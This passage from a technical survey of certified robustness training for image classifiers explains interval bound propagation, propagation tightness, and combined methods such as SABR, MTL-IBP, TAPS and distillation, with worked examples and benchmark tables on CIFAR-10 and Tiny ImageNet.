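Training with CROWN and RGS takes far more compute than IBP. On CIFAR-10, the five-layer network needs about 2.2 processor-hours per epoch, or roughly 350 for the full 160 epochs, while IBP training takes one hour. RGS only doubles the compute, and CROWN accounts for the rest of the increase. PGPE would need an estimated 48 processor-hours per epoch. The standard test network, CNN-7, is too large for CROWN training, which limits the accuracy CROWN can reach. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, plain IBP on CNN-7 reaches 55.99% certified accuracy, more than CROWN with RGS on the five-layer network. A wider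 five-layer network with RGS reaches 59.34%, but MTL-IBP on CNN-7 reaches 63.24%.

### What the experiments show about the cause

The clearest evidence comes from applying RGS to several relaxations on the same small network. On MNIST at radius 0.1, RGS raised certified accuracy from 90.04% to 91.88% for CROWN and from 88.76% to 90.71% for CROWN-IBP, but lowered it from 91.23% to 90.46% for IBP. If the noise RGS adds to the weights helped all training, IBP should have improved too. This fits the claim that rough losses make the tighter relaxations harder to train.

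It doesn't show which kind of roughness is responsible. RGS can't detect the jump in the one-neuron example, yet its gains in practice are similar to or larger than PGPE's on all but the smallest network. This suggests that the cause is sensitivity rather than discontinuity, although the effect of RGS near a jump is hard to predict in networks with many weights.

Rough losses also do not explain the results at large radii. Balauca and colleagues speculate that a large radius makes many more neurons unstable, so a network needs strong regularisation before any verifier can certify it. They suggest that interval bounds impose this regularisation, while CROWN may impose too little. Factors other than continuity, smoothness and sensitivity may also contribute, they say.

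Papers from 2026 accept the optimisation account without testing it further. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) attributes the popularity of IBP in training to its "favorable optimization properties" and notes that tighter bounds are preferred in complete verifiers. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* describes IBP as the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training methods. So tighter relaxations haven't displaced IBP in practice, but either the computation they require or the difficulty of optimising them could explain this.

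## What does interval training do to the network?

Successful IBP training changes the weights so that interval arithmetic only slightly overestimates the range of outputs. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller et al., 2023) measured this on a four-layer CIFAR-10 network at radius 8/255. The best possible output intervals were about 98% as wide as the IBP intervals after IBP training, but less than 1% as wide after adversarial training. However, the IBP-trained network classified 42.2% of clean images correctly, compared with 69.3% for the adversarially trained one.

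### Propagation tightness

Mao and colleagues define propagation tightness, separately for each output, as

$$\tau = \frac{\text{width of the smallest interval that contains all true outputs}}{\text{width of the IBP interval}}.$$

A value of 1 means that the interval bounds are exact, and a value near 0 means that they are very loose. The outputs should be logit differences, with the last layer folded in, because the smallest intervals for these differences determine whether a network is robust on a box. The smallest intervals for separate logits may not be enough to determine this.

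Tightness, $\tau$, is a ratio of two widths, so it differs from the interval width that Shi and colleagues penalise. Halving a layer's weights halves both widths and leaves $\tau$ unchanged.

For a deep linear network, which has several weight matrices but no activations, tightness has a simple formula. If $r$ contains the input radii, then

$$\tau_i = \frac{\big(|W_L \cdots W_2 W_1|\, r\big)_i}{\big(|W_L| \cdots |W_2|\,|W_1|\, r\big)_i}.$$

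ReLU networks are linear in a small enough neighbourhood of almost any input, so the same formula works for them once we remove the neurons that are off at that input. The resulting local tightness is exact for boxes too small to switch any neuron on or off, and an estimate for larger ones. Mao and colleagues compared it with exact values from mixed-integer programming on a small convolutional network. On MNIST, the error stayed below 0.5% up to the training radius of 0.05 and reached 2.2% at radius 0.1. On CIFAR-10, the estimate was about 1.2% too high for an IBP-trained network.

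### When interval bounds are exact

In a network with two linear layers, every hidden neuron $k$ provides a path from input $j$ to output $i$. The path's effect is the product of its two weights. The true effect of the input on the output is the sum of these products, but IBP adds up their absolute values. The two totals are equal only if no paths between the same input and output have opposite signs. Mao and colleagues prove that the bounds are exact on every box if and only if, for every $i$ and $j$,

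$$W^{(2)}_{ik} W^{(1)}_{kj} \ge 0 \text{ for all } k, \quad \text{or} \quad W^{(2)}_{ik} W^{(1)}_{kj} \le 0 \text{ for all } k.$$

Networks without negative weights satisfy this condition, but so do some networks with them. For example, take

$$W^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 \\ -3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The true effects and the totals that IBP uses are

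$$W^{(2)} W^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & -5 \\ -4 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad |W^{(2)}|\,|W^{(1)}| = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 5 \\ 4 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

They differ only in sign. At an input radius of 0.1, both methods give output radii of 1.0 and 0.7, so the tightness is 1 for both outputs.

A different pair of matrices fails the condition:

$$W^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W^{(2)} W^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ -3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad |W^{(2)}|\,|W^{(1)}| = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 4 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

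The first input reaches the first output through paths with effects 2 and −1, which partly cancel. At an input radius of 0.1, the first output has a true radius of 0.3 and an IBP radius of 0.7, so its tightness is 0.43. The second output has no conflicting paths, so its tightness is 1.

No other choice of non-zero weights gives exact bounds for this function. The four path effects through any single hidden neuron multiply to a perfect square, which is positive. In a network with exact bounds, each entry of the product matrix has the same sign as its paths, so the product of the four entries must also be positive. But for this function, that product is $1 \times 2 \times (-3) \times 4 = -24$.

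A conference poster by Mao and colleagues presents this matrix as one for which IBP can't be exact, but doesn't mention that this holds only if the weights are non-zero. If zeros are allowed, $W^{(2)}$ can be the identity matrix and $W^{(1)}$ the product matrix itself. The network then computes the same function and IBP is exact, because each hidden neuron feeds only one output and no paths can cancel.

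### What exactness rules out

In a two-layer linear network with no zero weights, exact bounds require every hidden neuron to have the same pattern of signs on its input weights, or the opposite pattern. Each output's overall dependence on the inputs must then follow that same pattern or its opposite. With ten inputs and ten outputs, choosing the 19 signs in one row and one column of the product matrix fixes the other 81. Adding layers makes the restriction stricter because more paths between each input and output must agree in sign.

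ReLU networks have more freedom because a neuron that is off removes its paths, and different neurons can be on for different images. Switching off neurons with conflicting paths is therefore another way to tighten the bounds. This may also help explain why Shi and colleagues found so many inactive neurons after IBP training.

### Tightness before training

At random weights, about half the paths between an input and an output are positive and half are negative. With $n$ hidden neurons, the true effect is a sum of $n$ terms with random signs, which grows only as $\sqrt{n}$. The IBP total has no cancellation and grows as $n$. For a two-layer linear network with Gaussian weights, Mao and colleagues derive an exact formula for the ratio of the expected widths, and for wide layers it is close to

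$$\tau \approx \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2n}}.$$

At $n = 500$ the tightness is 0.056, so the IBP intervals are about 18 times too wide. Quadrupling the network's width halves the tightness. A wide ReLU network is about $\sqrt{2}$ times as tight as a linear one because half its neurons are off, which has the same effect as halving the network's width. In simulations on MNIST, this ratio was 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one; the theoretical value is 1.414.

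Depth is more damaging. Mao and colleagues prove that tightness falls at least exponentially with the number of layers $L$:

$$\tau \le \tau(n_{\min})^{\lfloor L/2 \rfloor},$$

where $n_{\min}$ is the smallest hidden width and $\tau(n)$ is the two-layer value. For six linear layers with 500 neurons in each hidden layer, this gives at most 0.00018. The actual value is probably much lower. A rough calculation that isn't in the paper gives a factor of 0.056 for every hidden layer, or about $6 \times 10^{-7}$ in total.

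Since rescaling the weights doesn't change $\tau$, the initialisation of Shi and colleagues can't raise it. Training has to do that.

### Why training removes cancelling paths

Suppose two paths between an input and an output have effects of 3 and −2. Their combined effect is 1, but they add $5\epsilon$ to the IBP radius. A single path with an effect of 1 would compute the same function but add only $\epsilon$, so the IBP loss would be lower and the clean loss unchanged. In a real network, however, paths share weights, so removing one usually changes how other inputs affect other outputs and may make the network less accurate.

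Mao and colleagues prove a version of this for deep linear networks. Let $R(\epsilon)$ be the average IBP loss at radius $\epsilon$, so that $R(0)$ is the average clean loss. Under their assumptions,

$$\big\langle \nabla_\theta \big(R(\epsilon) - R(0)\big),\; \nabla_\theta \tau \big\rangle \le 0.$$

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so a very small step on the part of the loss that comes from the perturbation never lowers the tightness.

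One assumption is that tightness is the same for every pair of input and output. Another is that the true effects change more slowly than the IBP totals when the weights change. The relative rate of change of each true effect may be at most $c$ times that of the corresponding IBP total. The 2024 conference version by Mao and colleagues sets $c = \tfrac{1}{2}$. A later revision instead requires

$$2Mc(1 + c) \le 1 - c,$$

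where $M$ is the largest sum of absolute true effects on any output, and also assumes that inputs lie between −1 and 1. This condition is much stricter. It allows $c = \tfrac{1}{2}$ only if $M$ is at most $\tfrac{1}{3}$, and for $M = 10$ it limits $c$ to about 0.046. Mao and colleagues report that they have formalised the revised proofs in Lean.

The theorem describes the direction of a single step, and the clean part of the loss can still push tightness down. The evidence that tightness ends up near 1 comes from experiments, not from the theorem.

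### Tightness after training

The next table compares five training methods on the same four-layer CIFAR-10 network. COLT is a certified training method that doesn't use interval bounds. IBP-R adds interval bounds to adversarial training as a weak regulariser, and SABR uses IBP only on smaller boxes. Mao and colleagues certified the SABR and IBP networks with MN-BaB, with a limit of 200 seconds per image, and took the accuracies for COLT and IBP-R from earlier papers.

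| Method | Radius | Tightness | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | – |
| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | – |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
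| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

At both radii, clean accuracy falls as tightness rises. At 2/255, the IBP-trained network has by far the tightest bounds but the lowest certified accuracy, because a complete verifier can certify many images on networks with loose interval bounds. At 8/255, the two networks with the tightest bounds have the highest certified accuracy.

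The tightness values also fit the results of Gowal and colleagues on other networks, where switching from interval bounds to a stronger verifier helped far more at 2/255 than at 8/255.

Mao and colleagues trained a small convolutional network at radii from 0.00001 to 0.05 to study the effect of the radius. Tightness rose with the radius under IBP training, reaching 0.98, but barely changed under adversarial training. IBP's loss of clean accuracy also lowered certified accuracy at radii up to 0.005 (about 1.3/255). From 0.01 (about 2.6/255), the tighter bounds outweighed this loss.

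In another experiment, Mao and colleagues varied the tightness while keeping the target radius fixed at 2/255. SABR's setting $\lambda$ controls the size of its small box relative to the full one. At $\lambda = 1$ SABR is IBP, and at $\lambda = 0$ it is adversarial training. As they lowered $\lambda$ from 1, tightness dropped sharply, while clean and certified accuracy both rose. Certified accuracy stopped improving only when tightness fell below 0.5, at $\lambda = 0.4$. High certified accuracy at this radius therefore doesn't require nearly exact interval bounds, and such bounds can even reduce it.

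Tightness depended mainly on $\lambda\epsilon$, the radius of the box that SABR passes through the network, rather than on the target radius $\epsilon$. A SABR network trained with $\lambda = 0.5$ was about as tight as an IBP network trained at half the target radius. The same pattern appeared on MNIST, except at radii above 0.2.

### Why clean accuracy falls

A regulariser is anything in training that restricts the solutions a network can reach. Ordinary regularisers often improve performance on new data by preventing the network from memorising the training set. IBP's restriction is so strong that it can also prevent the network from fitting the training set. Useful features often depend on differences between inputs, and a network with shared neurons combines these features by letting the contributions of some paths cancel. IBP ignores this cancellation and penalises each of these paths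 at its full size.

If this explanation is right, more neurons should help, because the network can then use separate neurons for separate purposes, as the identity matrix did in the small example. Mao and colleagues tested this with fully connected networks with six hidden layers on MNIST at radius 0.1:

| Neurons per layer | Tightness | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.871 | 85.70% | 67.71% |
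| 200 | 0.857 | 88.42% | 73.77% |
| 400 | 0.803 | 90.31% | 79.89% |

The wider networks are slightly less tight but far more accurate. The gains are much smaller for CNN-7, which is already wide. Doubling its width raised IBP's certified accuracy from 55.85% to 56.18% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and from 19.46% to 19.92% on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP's certified accuracy fell from 34.17% to 33.98%, although Mao and colleagues write that width improved certified accuracy in all settings.

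Depth has a different effect. In networks with 3 to 13 layers trained at 2/255, IBP certified the largest share of *training* images at seven layers and a smaller share in deeper networks. Tightness was lowest at seven layers and rose again in deeper networks. Mao and colleagues conclude that deeper networks need stronger regularisation to offset their looser starting bounds. The experiment doesn't rule out that deep networks are simply harder to optimise with IBP.

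Compression is another source of lost accuracy. Images have many pixels but vary in far fewer independent ways, so an ordinary network can squeeze them through a narrow layer without losing much. Boxes do not survive this well. Mao and colleagues analyse data with $k$ independent directions, randomly oriented in a much larger input space. A linear network can compress such data to $k$ numbers and reconstruct it perfectly. But on average, the radius of the reconstructed box grows by a factor of about

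$$\frac{2}{\pi}\,k \;\text{ under IBP}, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi}} \;\text{ for the smallest possible box}.$$

For $k = 20$, these factors are about 13 and 3.5. Even the smaller factor reflects a real weakness, because an attacker who may change every input by $\epsilon$ can move a typical reconstructed value by about $3.5\epsilon$. A network with as many hidden neurons as inputs can copy each input instead, so the box doesn't grow. IBP training therefore favours wide layers and discourages a kind of compression that ordinary networks can use freely.

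Part of the accuracy loss comes from robustness itself, which may require giving up some useful features, rather than from intervals. The adversarially trained networks in the comparison also lose some accuracy this way, yet they were 18 points more accurate than the IBP networks at 2/255 and 27 points more accurate at 8/255. Those differences are only a rough measure of the accuracy lost to tight bounds, because nobody has certified that the adversarially trained networks are equally robust.

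### Certified training examples do not imply tight bounds

Wang and colleagues write that IBP certification "accurately reflects the true robustness" of a network once it covers every training example. This holds for the yes-or-no result on those examples, but the bounds used to reach it can still be very loose.

On a small box, IBP certifies an example if the clean margin is larger than the margin's IBP radius. With a clean margin of 3, an IBP radius of 2 and a true radius of 0.1, IBP certifies the example even though the tightness is only 0.05.

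The networks in the convergence theorem are far more extreme. (The following estimate is new.) With $m$ hidden neurons and output weights of ±1, tightness starts at about $\sqrt{2/m}$. The illustration with two MNIST digits needs about $10^{45}$ neurons, so its tightness starts at about $4 \times 10^{-23}$. Training can raise this value, but in the proof, every neuron stays so close to its starting weights that tightness remains below about $10^{-13}$. IBP would certify every training image with intervals more than ten trillion times wider than necessary. This would be possible only because the allowed radius, about $10^{-26}$, is so small that even these intervals are narrower than the margins.

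A milder form of this appears in real training. When Mao and colleagues trained networks with very small radii, the networks had low IBP loss at the training radius, but their tightness was also low. Their IBP loss was high at a larger radius.

Certifying the training set also doesn't guarantee anything about new images. The network with one bump per training example has exact bounds on every training box but is useless outside those boxes.

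In practice, IBP training on CIFAR-10 usually ends in the opposite situation from the theorem, with bounds that are nearly exact at large radii but many training examples still uncertified. At a radius of 2/255, the certified share of the training set was still rising when Mao and colleagues widened CNN-7 to 16 times its normal width.

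## What do methods that combine interval bounds with attacks achieve?

At small perturbation radii, methods that combine interval bounds with attacks reach much higher clean and certified accuracy than pure IBP. At large radii, they improve clean accuracy but barely change certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, carefully tuned versions certify about 64.5% of the test images, compared with 56% for pure IBP. At 8/255, both certify about 35%. The loss under attack is too low to make a network certifiable, and the IBP loss is so high that it over-regularises the network, so the combined methods train on a loss between the two.

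### SABR: a small box around an attacked input

Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, pass only part of the allowed box through the network. Their method, SABR (short for "small adversarial bounding regions"), computes the loss in four steps:

1. Run a PGD attack on the full box and keep the point $x^*$ with the highest loss.
2. Choose a smaller radius $\tau = \lambda\epsilon$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.
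3. Move $x^*$ inwards, just far enough that a box of radius $\tau$ around the new point $x'$ fits inside the full box.
4. Run IBP on this small box and evaluate the cross-entropy at the resulting limits.

If $\underline{m}_j(x', \tau)$ is the IBP lower limit on a logit difference over the small box, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SABR}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{-\underline{m}_j(x',\,\tau)}\Big).$$

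With $\lambda = 1$ this is the IBP loss, and as $\lambda$ approaches 0 it becomes the adversarial loss.

Shrinking the box reduces the looseness more than proportionally. An affine layer multiplies every radius by a fixed factor, which Müller and colleagues found to be between 10 and 100 for most layers. With ReLU, the factor can grow with the radius. If a neuron's input interval is centred at −1, its output is always 0 up to a radius of 1. At radius 2 the output ranges from 0 to 1, and at radius 4 from 0 to 3, so doubling the radius triples the width. Müller and colleagues prove that the average output radius of a ReLU layer grows faster than the input radius whenever negative centres are more common than positive ones of the same size, as they usually are after certified training.

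### MTL-IBP and TAPS

De Palma and others proposed a simpler combination in 2024. Their MTL-IBP loss is a weighted average:

$$L_{\text{MTL-IBP}} = (1 - \alpha)\, L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

CC-IBP is closely related to MTL-IBP but averages the logit differences instead of the losses. For each wrong class $j$, it computes $(1 - \alpha)\, m_j(x_{\text{adv}}) + \alpha\, \underline{m}_j$, where $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacked input, and then applies cross-entropy. Because cross-entropy is convex, the MTL-IBP loss is never below the CC-IBP loss for the same $\alpha$.

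According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, SABR, MTL-IBP and CC-IBP each have a setting that continuously increases the loss from the adversarial loss to the IBP loss. Losses with this property are called expressive.

TAPS, which Mao and others introduced in 2023, divides the network instead of the loss. As Melis and colleagues describe it, IBP handles the first part of the network and an attack handles the second. Write the network as $g(h(x))$ and let $H$ be the IBP box for the outputs of $h$. The attack then searches $H$, rather than the input box, for the values that make $g$ perform worst. In symbols, this amounts to

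$$L_{\text{TAPS}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{-\hat{m}_j}\Big),$$

where $\hat{m}_j$ is the smallest value of logit difference $j$ that the attack finds in $H$. The box $H$ is too large, which makes the loss too high, and the attack may miss the worst point, which makes it too low. The two errors partly cancel. A variant called STAPS starts from SABR's small box.

TAPS needs much more computation than SABR or MTL-IBP because it runs a separate attack for every class. According to the formulas for training time that Melis and colleagues list, a SABR or MTL-IBP step with eight attack iterations takes about 10 times as long as an ordinary training step, while a TAPS step takes 46 times as long with ten classes and half the computation in each part of the network.

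### The losses on one example

The small two-input network that illustrated IBP has the margin

$$m(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + 1,$$

with the original input at $(2, 1)$ and a radius of 1. At that input, only $x_2$ affects the margin. A gradient attack lowers $x_2$ as far as it can and stops at $(2, 0)$, where the margin is 1. This is the true minimum, with a loss of 0.31, compared with an IBP loss of 1.31.

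For SABR with $\lambda = 0.5$, the small box has radius 0.5. Its centre moves from $(2, 0)$ to $(2, 0.5)$ so that the box fits inside the full perturbation box. It covers $x_1$ from 1.5 to 2.5 and $x_2$ from 0 to 1, so the first hidden neuron lies between 1.5 and 3.5 and the second between 0.5 and 2.5. The lower bound on the margin is $1.5 - 2.5 + 1 = 0$, so the SABR loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The MTL-IBP loss with $\alpha = 0.5$ is the average of the attack loss, 0.31, and the IBP loss, 1.31, which is 0.81.

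For other settings, the SABR bound is $1 - 2\lambda$ and the MTL-IBP loss is $0.31 + \alpha$:

| $\lambda$ or $\alpha$ | SABR bound on the margin | SABR loss | MTL-IBP loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 1 | −1 | 1.31 | 1.31 |

In this network, CC-IBP gives exactly the same values as SABR. TAPS, with the split after the hidden layer, gives 1.31, the same as IBP. The part after the split is affine, so the attack finds the worst corner of the hidden box and doesn't produce an underestimate to offset the overestimate from the interval bounds. TAPS can improve on IBP only if the part after the split contains ReLUs.

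### What training gives up, and why the certificates still hold

All the losses in the table are at least as high as the true worst-case loss of 0.31, but only because the attack found the worst point. In the one-input network with $c = 8$, by contrast, the gradient attack stops at $x = -1$ and misses the failure at $x = 1$. For any $\lambda$ up to 0.75, SABR's small box doesn't reach the region where the second neuron is on. The SABR loss is then 0.31, although the true worst-case loss is 1.31, and the harmful weight $c$ receives no gradient.

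MTL-IBP also underestimates the worst case in this network if $\alpha$ is below 0.37. But its IBP term always covers the full box, so training still lowers $c$ for any positive $\alpha$. This advantage may matter little in practice, because attacks with random starts rarely fail so completely.

A low training loss therefore no longer proves that an example is robust, and a misleading loss can lower certified accuracy. The final certificate is still valid because it depends only on the finished weights and the verifier. For example, a complete verifier applied to the network with $c = 8$ would find the failure at $x = 1$ and would not certify the input.

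What users do lose is cheap verification. Kaulen and colleagues list two certified accuracies for the originally published MTL-IBP settings on CIFAR-10:

| Radius | Certified with CROWN | Certified with complete verification |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 51.35% | 63.24% |
| 8/255 | 34.64% | 35.44% |

At the smaller radius, almost 12 points depend on the slower verifier. Melis and colleagues needed about 7 hours to train one network of this kind and 72 hours to verify it on the test set. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* acknowledges that branch and bound is too slow to certify individual inputs in real time.

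### Results after careful tuning

Papers on certified training used to compare a new method, which its inventors had tuned, with published results for older ones. CTBENCH put the methods into one codebase and tuned them by grid search, which raised certified accuracy for most of them but sometimes lowered clean accuracy.

Kaulen and colleagues argue that a single result per method is still misleading, because every method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. They compare Pareto fronts instead. A configuration belongs to the front if no other configuration is at least as good on both measures and better on one. To find the fronts, they used Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier runs to choose which settings to try next. During the search they measured certified accuracy with fast, incomplete verifiers, and used the complete verifier α,β-CROWN only for configurations on the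 front.

The next table gives clean accuracy first and certified accuracy second. The "earlier paper" is the one that proposed the method, except for IBP, where it is the paper by Shi and colleagues. Kaulen and colleagues list two configurations per method, and the table shows the configuration with the higher certified accuracy.

| Setting | Method | Earlier paper | CTBENCH | Kaulen and colleagues |
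|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 66.84%, 52.85% | 67.49%, 55.99% | 69.18%, 55.99% |
| | TAPS or STAPS | – | 77.05%, 64.21% | – |
| | SABR | 79.24%, 62.84% | 77.86%, 63.61% | 80.15%, 64.44% |
| | MTL-IBP | 80.11%, 63.24% | 78.82%, 64.41% | 79.87%, 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.94%, 34.97% | 48.51%, 35.28% | 50.98%, 35.35% |
| | TAPS or STAPS | – | 49.96%, 35.25% | – |
| | SABR | 52.38%, 35.13% | 52.71%, 35.34% | 54.93%, 34.96% |
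| | MTL-IBP | 53.35%, 35.44% | 54.28%, 35.41% | 54.18%, 35.27% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 25.92%, 17.87% | 26.77%, 19.82% | 32.12%, 21.60% |
| | TAPS or STAPS | – | 30.63%, 22.31% | – |
| | SABR | 28.85%, 20.46% | 30.58%, 20.96% | 40.61%, 28.86% |
| | MTL-IBP | 37.56%, 26.09% | 35.97%, 27.73% | 39.75%, 30.67% |

Some earlier configurations were badly under-tuned. On Tiny ImageNet, SABR gains about 8 points of certified accuracy and 10 points of clean accuracy over its CTBENCH result. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* independently supports this, reporting that SABR averaged 41.13% clean and 26.46% certified accuracy over four runs.

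Better tuning of the old methods also makes recent progress look smaller. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, retuning shrinks the gap in certified accuracy between CROWN-IBP and MTL-IBP from the published 9.3 points to 3.6, but on Tiny ImageNet the gap stays above 8 points after both are retuned. At 8/255, no method in the table certifies more than 0.5 points above the best IBP result. The same is true on MNIST at radius 0.3, where retuned IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP all certify between 93.5% and 94%. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled.

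SABR reaches higher clean accuracy than MTL-IBP, which matches or exceeds SABR's certified accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, the SABR configuration with the highest clean accuracy reaches 42.10% clean and 27.42% certified accuracy. MTL-IBP's clean accuracy is 2.35 points lower and its certified accuracy is 3.25 points higher. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR reaches 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy, a clear lead over MTL-IBP in clean accuracy. MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is only 0.1 points above SABR's best, far less than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of up to 0.5 points.

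The methods are harder to rank at 8/255, where the differences between them are too small to support a firm conclusion. Kaulen and colleagues write that IBP and CROWN-IBP do best when clean accuracy matters most, and that SABR and MTL-IBP do best when certified accuracy matters most, but the individual results they list suggest the opposite. SABR has the highest clean accuracy (56.06%, with 34.26% certified accuracy), and IBP has the highest certified accuracy. The paper's full fronts contain more configurations than these.

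The search ranked configurations using fast verifiers, a weakness that particularly affects the combined methods because many of their certificates come from the complete verifier. Rankings from the fast and complete verifiers agreed fairly well on most benchmarks, with an average rank correlation of 0.76. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the correlation was only 0.33, so the search may have missed better configurations. As with IBP and CROWN-IBP, tuning on the test set probably inflated these results.

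### Learning from a robust teacher

Two papers from 2026 use knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network as well as to predict the labels. The teacher is an adversarially trained network, which is accurate but hard to certify, and it stays fixed while the student trains. The student has the same architecture, and its loss also includes interval bounds.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* makes the student imitate the teacher's features, which are the outputs of the last hidden layer. The method, CC-Dist, adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss:

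$$L_{\text{CC-Dist}} = L_{\text{CC-IBP}} + \beta \sum_i \max\big\{(\underline{h}_i - t_i)^2,\; (\overline{h}_i - t_i)^2\big\}.$$

Here $t_i$ is the teacher's feature on the unperturbed input. The limits $\underline{h}_i$ and $\overline{h}_i$ are weighted averages of the student's feature under attack and its IBP limits, with the same $\alpha$ as in the CC-IBP loss. The penalty is small only if the student's whole feature interval stays close to the teacher's value. The table gives clean and certified accuracy, averaged over six runs.

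| Setting | CC-IBP | CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83%, 63.51% | 81.59%, 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13%, 34.89% | 55.18%, 35.05% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31%, 26.45% | 43.86%, 27.61% |
| ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, 1/255 | 26.41%, 13.56% | 28.62%, 14.12% |

Every gain is larger than the statistical uncertainty except the one in certified accuracy at 8/255. The certified accuracy in the last row is also well above the 6.13% that Gowal and colleagues reported in 2019 for the same image size and radius.

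Melis and colleagues distil the teacher's predicted probabilities instead of its features. Their method, AD-CERT, replaces the adversarial term of MTL-IBP:

$$L_{\text{AD-CERT}} = (1 - \alpha)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(x) \,\|\, P_{\text{student}}(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + \alpha\, L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

The KL divergence measures how far the student's probabilities on the attacked input are from the teacher's on the original. Ordinary cross-entropy always rewards a larger margin, whereas the distillation term has a finite target. If the teacher assigns 90% to the correct class and 5% to another, the term is smallest when the student's logits for those classes differ by $\log(0.9/0.05) \approx 2.9$. Melis and colleagues suggest that this gentler objective is easier to combine with interval bounds.

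The next table compares both methods with the retuned methods that don't use a teacher. For SABR, it shows the configuration with the higher clean accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT | 79.21%, 65.08% | 53.69%, 35.84% | 40.06%, 28.19% |
| CC-Dist | 81.59%, 64.43% | 55.18%, 35.05% | 43.86%, 27.61% |
| SABR, retuned | 81.96%, 64.11% | 56.06%, 34.26% | 42.10%, 27.42% |
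| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.87%, 64.54% | 54.18%, 35.27% | 39.75%, 30.67% |
| SORTNET | 67.72%, 56.94% | 54.84%, 40.39% | 25.69%, 18.18% |

Among ReLU networks on CIFAR-10, AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy, by about half a point. On Tiny ImageNet, MTL-IBP certifies 2.5 points more without a teacher. Retuned SABR roughly matches CC-Dist on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, so tuning alone can achieve about as much as distillation in that setting. These comparisons favour the retuned methods, because each of their results is the best of a large search while CC-Dist's are averages. Kaulen and colleagues didn't include distillation in their search, so it isn't known how much combining tuning with distillation would help.

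The baselines in the distillation papers were not all tuned equally. Melis and colleagues copied most of their baseline results from CTBENCH, then adjusted AD-CERT's own settings and, at 8/255, its choice of teacher. Their largest reported advantage over feature distillation, 5.40 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, comes from running CC-Dist with AD-CERT's settings. CC-Dist certified 59.80% in that test but 64.60% in its published version, and against the published result the advantage is about half a point. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that further tuning of CC-Dist might narrow the gap. The comparison between CC-Dist and CC-IBP is more careful, with repeated runs of both methods and a fixed formula for $\beta$ in the main experiments. But the main text of the CC-Dist paper doesn't report how much each baseline was tuned, so the tuning may not have been equal.

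The limit of about 35% at 8/255 doesn't apply to all certified training. At that radius, SORTNET certifies 4.5 points more than AD-CERT, though it is far behind at the smaller radii. SORTNET's architecture guarantees that no output changes by more than the largest change to any input coordinate. It isn't a ReLU network and doesn't train on interval bounds.

Networks trained for certification still lose a lot of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the clean accuracy of AD-CERT's student is 9 points below its teacher's at 2/255 and 20 points below at 8/255. Better verifiers alone can't recover much certified accuracy. Under AutoAttack, a strong set of attacks, the student's accuracy is 68.39% at 2/255 and 36.69% at 8/255. The share of inputs on which the student is truly robust can't exceed these figures, so a perfect verifier would raise certified accuracy by at most 3.3 points at 2/255 and 0.9 points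 at 8/255.

### No convergence theorem for the combined losses

Wang and colleagues' theorem covers only the pure IBP loss, and none of the works discussed here proves a similar result for SABR, MTL-IBP, TAPS or distillation. Existing theory describes the values of these losses for given weights, such as how they grow with $\lambda$ or $\alpha$, but not the outcome of training.

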